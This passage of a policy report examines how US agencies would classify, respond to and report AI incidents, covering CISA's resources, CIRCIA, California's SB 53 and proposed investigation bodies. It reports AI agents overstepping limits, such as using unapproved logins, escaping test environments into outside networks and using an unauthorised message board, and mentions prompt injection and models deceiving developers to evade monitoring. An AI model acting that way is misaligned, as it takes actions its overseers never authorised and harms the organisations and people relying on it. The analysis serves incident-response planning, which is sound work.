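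The invented fact is the hardest to classify. Federal law describes integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. If the system wrote the second job into Mrs Okafor's official record, it arguably modified that record improperly. If the job appeared only in a summary the caseworker read, the record is intact and there may be no incident, even though Mrs Okafor still lost her payments.

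This case probably isn't a control incident, because a caseworker stopped the payments. If an agent had stopped them itself, despite a rule that a person must approve each decision, the agency could call the unapproved decision a control incident, whether or not the second job was real.

In the overreach case, the two agencies could respond to the same event with different procedures. The tax agency would see an unknown user on one of its logins and would have good reason to follow the 2021 playbook. The benefits agency would find that the playbook doesn't apply once it knew its own agent was responsible.

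The benefits agency would also have to establish whether an attacker was involved. An attacker might have planted the login in the old file, along with a hidden suggestion to use it, which would make the event a prompt injection and not a control incident. The agency can't tell which it was until someone has gone through everything the agent read.

The misuse case matters less to the agency than its place in the table might suggest. Nelson put AI-assisted phishing outside the working definition that NIST shares with CISA's collaboration playbook, but the ordinary response to the caseworkers' stolen passwords still works whether or not the criminal used AI to write the email.

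### Where responders have little to follow

NIST's categories cover all five cases, but NIST has not yet published a procedure for responding to an AI-induced incident.

Existing procedures mostly work for the prompt injection and the victims of the phishing email. The chatbot's developer has less guidance on when to close an account or which other companies to warn.

For overreach, an agency can borrow from the ten practices in the October guidance. One practice includes a control policy, which lists situations and the planned response to each, and software to enforce it. The benefits agency could decide in advance that if an agent uses a login that isn't on its approved list, the software will end the session and call the duty officer. But the guidance is voluntary, and, as Hale notes, the agencies aimed it especially at models that developers have not yet released and those with reduced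 safeguards. An agency that runs a finished product is not the main intended audience.

Responders have the least to follow when a system invents facts. Suppose the benefits agency discovers the mistake about Mrs Okafor and wants to know how many other people have similar mistakes in their summaries. The system has written 40,000 summaries since its last update. Staff check a random 400 against the files and find invented facts in six, or 1.5%, which suggests about 600 faulty summaries in all. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 220 to 1,300.

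The agency can't find these summaries by searching for something suspicious, because an invented job looks just like a real one. At ten minutes each, checking all 40,000 would take almost 6,700 hours, more than three years' work for one person. It would make more sense to start with the people who have lost money. If caseworkers cut or stopped payments in 900 of the cases, a team of ten could check those in about two days.

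Meanwhile the agency has to decide whether to restore the payments before it finishes checking, what to tell claimants, and whether caseworkers may keep using the system. CISA's playbook has no steps for any of this. Benefits agencies can correct wrong decisions, but often only if a claimant appeals, and the claimant may not know that the reason given came from a faulty summary.

The drift case is somewhat better covered. Water operators already have emergency procedures for unsafe water, whatever the cause, so visitors to the park would get a warning. But those procedures may not include taking an AI model out of service. Someone has to decide when to do that and what evidence would justify turning the model back on, and make sure that staff still know how to set doses by hand. Before restarting the model, the plant needs to know whether it is accurate with the new river chemistry. The October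 guidance tells developers to check an agent's containment before restarting it, which wouldn't help here because the model never escaped.

Brennen's short-term containment plan would cover the first days of either case, but Brennen says few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. The Future Society's report says that response capacity "exists on paper only". Federal agencies don't yet seem to have even written plans for invented facts and drift.

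NIST's planned work may fill only part of this gap. The workstream on misuse and malfunction that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May was to focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". Unsafe drinking water is clearly a matter of public safety, but Mrs Okafor's payments probably aren't, even though an error like that could hurt thousands of people.

NIST's November announcement does not list separate recommendations on malfunction among the main areas for future work. Advice for a benefits agency that bought its system from someone else would not obviously belong in either the planned update to SP 800-61, which Nelson describes as guidance for cybersecurity incidents, or the possible resources for model developers.

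### One procedure or two

NIST has so far leaned towards treating attacks and failures separately, holding separate workshop sessions and planning separate workstreams for them. There are good arguments both for this approach and for a single procedure.

#### The case for one procedure

Responders often have to act before they know the cause. An alarm about falling accuracy could mean a poisoned model or a drought, and Brennen warns that finding out which may take weeks. If an agency has one procedure for attacks and another for malfunctions, its staff have to choose between them before they know which applies. The 2021 playbook makes this worse by requiring confirmed malice, because a team that waits for confirmation may do nothing while the model keeps setting doses.

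The first steps are also much the same in either case. Staff at the water plant should stop using the model, dose by hand, and save the model and its data. Saul advises organisations to prepare one containment decision tree for an AI system, a chart of questions that leads responders to a course of action. The questions include what staff can isolate without stopping production and what would happen if they did nothing. They can answer both questions without knowing whether there is an attacker.

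Saul also recommends recording what drift looks like in a system and where an attack could hide behind "normal" behaviour. The same people would need both descriptions to tell an attack from a malfunction, so putting them in separate manuals would be wasteful.

Cases can also change category during the response. Hugging Face had been responding to an intrusion for days before it learned that another company's test agents were responsible. If attacks and failures with no attacker had separate procedures, a team in that position might have to hand the case to other people during an emergency.

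#### The case for two

After the first day, attacks and malfunctions require different work. Investigators of an attack look for altered files, hidden instructions and misused accounts, while investigators of a malfunction compare the model's answers with correct ones and ask whether its training data covered the new conditions. The remedies also differ. Responders to an attack might remove a malicious email and close the attacker's account, but if a model failed because its training data included no droughts, they might need to retrain it.

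Different people are also responsible. A head of computer security can decide to cut off a compromised account, but probably knows little about chlorine or benefits rules. If security staff lead the response to Mrs Okafor's case, they may declare the incident over when the software is working again, though she still hasn't been paid.

Responders to an attack also try to keep their work secret from the attacker. When a system invents facts, there is no attacker, so the agency should tell caseworkers at once to stop relying on the summaries. A single procedure for both, written by security specialists, could delay a warning that should go out within minutes.

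Counting every invented fact as an incident would also create too many cases. The benefits agency would have about 600 incidents from one system. Its security team could not investigate them all, and reporting each one to CISA within an hour would help nobody.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, because people use general-purpose AI in so many fields, the harms can vary widely in form, setting and the people they affect. This is a reason to involve specialists, but it also suggests that a single procedure for all malfunctions might be too general, since a water engineer and a benefits lawyer would need quite different instructions.

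#### Combining them

The argument for a single procedure is strongest for the first hours of an incident, and most arguments for two procedures concern what happens later. An agency could therefore use the same steps to contain any serious AI failure and preserve evidence, then divide the work once it has some idea of the cause.

At the water plant, the first hour would be the same in every case. Staff would switch to manual dosing and save copies of the model, the recent sensor readings and the access logs. A chemist would then compare the sensors with laboratory samples while a security analyst compared the stored files with their fingerprints. If the fingerprints matched, the logs looked normal and the change in the river explained the bad dose, the water engineers would take over. The security analyst would keep the evidence in case the explanation proved wrong.

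Staff should preserve evidence as if there had been an attack, even when they suspect an accident. Doing so after an accident wastes some storage and a few hours of work, but if staff overwrite the logs after an attack, they may never find out what happened. The warning to caseworkers is different, because staff can usually tell them to stop relying on a system without revealing what staff know about the cause.

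CISA could cover these failures with a small change to the 2021 playbook, which the White House already wants it to revise. Agencies must already treat an attack as a possible major incident until they can reasonably rule that out. CISA could likewise have them treat a serious, unexplained AI failure as a possible attack until they can reasonably rule that out, so the response would start without anyone having to confirm an attack. Agencies would still need separate instructions for repairing a faulty model and compensating the people it harmed.

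The change would bring more false alarms, and CISA would have to help with some cases that turned out to be caused by bad weather or bad data. Keeping the existing threshold of a possible major incident would limit the extra work. For example, an invented job in one claimant's summary would not meet that threshold, but hundreds of wrongly stopped payments might.

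## Who would respond, and who must report

CISA would have to handle many of these extra cases, and it has lost more than a quarter of its staff since January 2025. Its latest reported workforce is 2,389, down from about 3,300, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Nick Andersen, now the acting director, told Congress in March 2026 that the number had fallen further during a DHS shutdown, but he gave no new figure.

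Some of those who left will be hard to replace. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, mentions David Stern, the driving force behind a programme for warning organisations about ransomware. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator they had noticed "reduced responsiveness and support". In August a group of House Democrats asked Congress's audit office, GAO, to examine the effects of the staffing cuts, and GAO was still deciding whether to do so.

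### Cutting and hiring at once

The White House has proposed further cuts to CISA for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, but news reports differ on their size. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) puts the programme cuts at roughly $700 million and the net reduction, after transfers and other adjustments, at about $360 million. Cybersecurity Dive puts the net cut at $386 million. According to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, CISA would be left with $2.49 billion, which makes the net cut about 13%.

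The proposal would also remove 867 positions, leaving 2,865. Because many positions are empty, CISA would still have nearly 500 more positions than the number of employees it last reported, so it could still hire.

The programme cuts are a better guide to CISA's ability to respond. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the part of CISA that hunts for intruders and manages vulnerabilities would lose $15.2 million. CISA would carry out perhaps 240 fewer penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The system that combines threat data from across the agency would lose 55% of its funding. But a programme that protects federal networks would get $66 million more for procurement, and CISA would add 137 posts it considers critical.

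Congress can reject any of this, and it was behind schedule on funding bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five for the fiscal year on 16 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began.

DHS has promised to rebuild CISA. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people over roughly a year, once the Senate confirmed a new director. As of August, CISA had not had a confirmed director since the Biden administration. In September, about 250 recruits had tentative offers and were waiting for start dates, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Even if all 600 arrived and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,990 employees, some 300 fewer than in January 2025.

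CAISI, the NIST office that tests AI models, is far smaller than CISA. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, about 0.4% of CISA's proposed budget. An office of that size could advise responders on a few serious incidents but probably could not send specialists to many.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026 CISA published an advisory on "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. The advisory reported "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

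With tools such as Artex and Cairn, a person describes a goal in ordinary words and AI agents turn it into commands. These are attacks carried out with AI, so the existing playbooks mostly suit them. CISA says the tools let attackers work faster, against more targets and by more routes, but do not change their tactics.

Fast attacks are a problem for the reporting procedure. In some cases Canadian officials handled, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. A US agency that took its full hour to notify CISA, then waited up to another hour for a reply before acting, could lose most of that time.

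The volume of incidents may be harder to deal with. Private response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. If CISA's caseload grew at the same rate, with 28% fewer staff, it would have 1.8 to 2.8 times as many incidents per employee. This estimate is rough because many employees do other work and CISA has not published its caseload. An agency that can't get help from CISA may also find private firms busy.

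AI failures that involve no attacker would need the same responders as break-ins. A manager handling a dozen break-ins is unlikely to send anyone to look at a benefits system that invents facts.

### A task force without CISA

Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it and reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other members named, none of them from DHS, were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

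The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA already works with infrastructure operators every day, but Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that public discussion of the group had left CISA out. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle without it. Unlike a committee of senior officials, CISA has regional advisers who know the local water company, although the budget request would remove 71 of its field advisers.

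CISA still has some role in AI policy. It helped write the October guidance on AI agents, and the White House's June executive order gave CISA's director a consulting role. Its officials may also advise the task force privately. But an infrastructure operator with an AI emergency could reasonably be unsure whether to call CISA or the task force first.

The task force discussed incident reporting at a meeting on 12 November. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, says that the task force's vice chair, Pentagon official Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin notes that AI companies had often disclosed that summer's breakouts weeks or months late.

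Common standards would make companies' reports easier to compare, but they would not by themselves require anyone to report. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a "coordinated" federal effort. For most companies, however, reporting AI incidents to the federal government remained voluntary.

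### What infrastructure companies will have to report

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Some companies must report to other bodies, such as defence contractors, which report to the Pentagon.

Congress voted in March 2022 to widen the duty to report to CISA, through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a covered organisation will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

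CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and later targets in May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the rule was still pending on 10 November. Cybersecurity Dive expected the final rule to be pared back from the draft because many companies had asked for a narrower scope.

The draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to an estimate by Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks, reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). It includes organisations above a size threshold and some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. CISA could subpoena an organisation that failed to report, and the government could take the matter to court. Reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests,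 and officials could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions, though the organisation could still face action over the incident itself.

Organisations would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, including logs and other technical evidence. This would help anyone investigating an AI system if the logs existed, but the requirement wouldn't make companies record their models' inputs and actions.

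A reporting duty also creates work for CISA, which would have to read the reports quickly enough to warn other potential victims. If one covered organisation in 20 had a single reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, or 43 a day.

### Whether an agent's unprompted action would count

CIRCIA uses much of the general federal definition of an incident, including the phrase "without lawful authority", but leaves out events that threaten harm without causing it. Under the 2024 draft, an incident is substantial if it has one of four effects:

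- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations
- disruption of its business or services
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company

The draft applies whatever the cause, so an organisation need not show that a person attacked it.

Suppose an AI developer's test agent escapes, breaks into a large hospital's network and wipes the appointment system. The hospital would have to report the incident, but would probably describe an unknown intruder because it would not know where the agent came from. The developer might have a full record of the agent's commands, but CIRCIA would not require it to report the incident because the duty falls on the organisation that suffers it. CISA could therefore receive the hospital's report without ever learning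 that an AI company could explain what happened.

A developer might have to report damage to its own systems. The outage that OpenAI's agents caused in July 2026 could arguably meet the draft rule's tests, but only if OpenAI were a covered organisation. AI is not a separate critical infrastructure sector, so OpenAI's coverage would depend on how the final rule treats AI companies within existing sectors. A proposal to designate AI as a new sector, which Johnson covered in August, could make this clearer if CISA updated the rule to match.

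The hardest case is an agent that damages the systems of the company using it. Suppose an electricity company tells an agent to remove unused accounts from its control system, and the agent deletes one that a substation needs, cutting power to part of a town. The disruption is serious, but it is unclear whether the agent acted without lawful authority. CIRCIA exempts incidents that someone causes in good faith at the owner's specific request, which protects authorised security testers. The company's lawyers could argue that the agent was doing what the company had asked, while CISA could reply that nobody had asked it to delete an account in use. An example in the final rule would help both sides.

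A dosing model that goes wrong in a drought probably isn't a cyber incident under CIRCIA or the general federal definition. CIRCIA also excludes near misses, so even if the law had covered OpenAI, finding the agents' message board on 27 June probably would not have required a report.

CISA's reporting form reflects the agency's focus on attackers. Mascellino reports that a version released in November asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An AI agent that uses a password it found in an old file is perhaps closest to an insider threat, but an analyst looking for incidents involving AI agents might not think to check that category.

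### California's narrower duty on AI developers

California law makes the developer responsible for reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

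- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring it out.

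The law is therefore much narrower than the phrase "loss of control" suggests. The agents that entered outside companies' systems in 2026 caused no reported injuries, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden their actions in the four incidents it described, and the OpenAI agents' use of an unauthorised message board is not necessarily deception. Both companies may have had no duty to report these events to California.

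Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before any incident, but only if the developer had recognised it. Large developers that break the reporting rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting standards in place of its own, which could matter if the White House task force finishes its standards.

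| Who reports | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | A cybersecurity incident | CISA, within one hour of determining that it has happened | Mandatory |
| Infrastructure organisations covered by CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA, within 72 hours or 24 hours respectively | Mandatory once the final rule takes effect; still pending on 10 November 2026 |
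| Frontier AI developers, under SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In effect from 1 January 2026 |
| AI developers, under the October 2026 federal guidance | A control incident | The federal government | Voluntary |

### Investigating after the event

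A report made within 72 hours will often be wrong about the cause. Anthropic had all the records and still took about two months to replace its first explanation of its models' behaviour. A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks, and that body could examine such records independently.

The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In its best-known report, the board blamed a 2023 theft of government emails partly on Microsoft's security failures. The board had no power to demand documents, and some critics objected that members from security companies might have to judge their competitors. DHS dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

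A body investigating AI incidents would need access to the model as well as the logs. Anthropic revised its account after re-running its models, and a body that received only written reports could not have re-run them. The investigating body would also need staff who could do this work, and it would compete with AI companies to hire them.

### Response compared with rules before release

The plan relies on security and incident response, and would not require developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Supporters argue that approval rules slow down useful products along with dangerous ones. Delay can also harm security by leaving agencies with older models that are easier to attack.

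Regulators also can't require tests for dangers that nobody has thought of. Few people writing a rule in 2025 would have asked whether every exercise in a hacking test could be solved. Anthropic began asking outside testers to confirm this only after its own incidents. Other failures depend on how a customer uses a model, so a test before release might never reveal them.

The main objection to relying on incident response is that some harm is permanent. If an assistant leaks medical records, a benefits agency can switch it off, but the recipient still knows what the records contain. When a developer withdraws a model from its own servers, people who have downloaded the weights keep their copies. For harms such as help with making a biological weapon, prevention is much better than a good response afterwards.

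Someone must also notice and report an incident before others can respond. One of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for about seven months. Experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) said that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge for defenders, and GAO warned that the government was not keeping pace with cyber threats. If developers keep incidents private, other companies cannot learn from them.

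The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejected a choice between safety and progress in the title of its November 2025 report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that this choice is too simple. They happened during tests before release, so a rule that only barred developers from selling unsafe models would not have stopped them, and might even have led to more such testing. A rule to prevent the break-ins would have had to cover the testing itself, for instance by requiring an outside check that the test environment was sealed.

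Another possibility is to regulate particular uses of AI. GAO's policy options for AI cybersecurity tools include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions, keeping a simpler fallback ready, and restricting autonomous AI in consequential work until someone has certified it. A water regulator could apply the same ideas to chlorine dosing. Engineers would have to show that the model worked with unusual river chemistry before it set doses unsupervised, and plant staff would have to practise manual dosing.

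This would not delay the model's release to anyone else, and responders would have fewer emergencies to handle. But each use would need its own tests, and CAISI looks too small to certify all the uses. The bodies that already regulate water, medicine or benefits would have to do most of the work, and they would need their own AI specialists.
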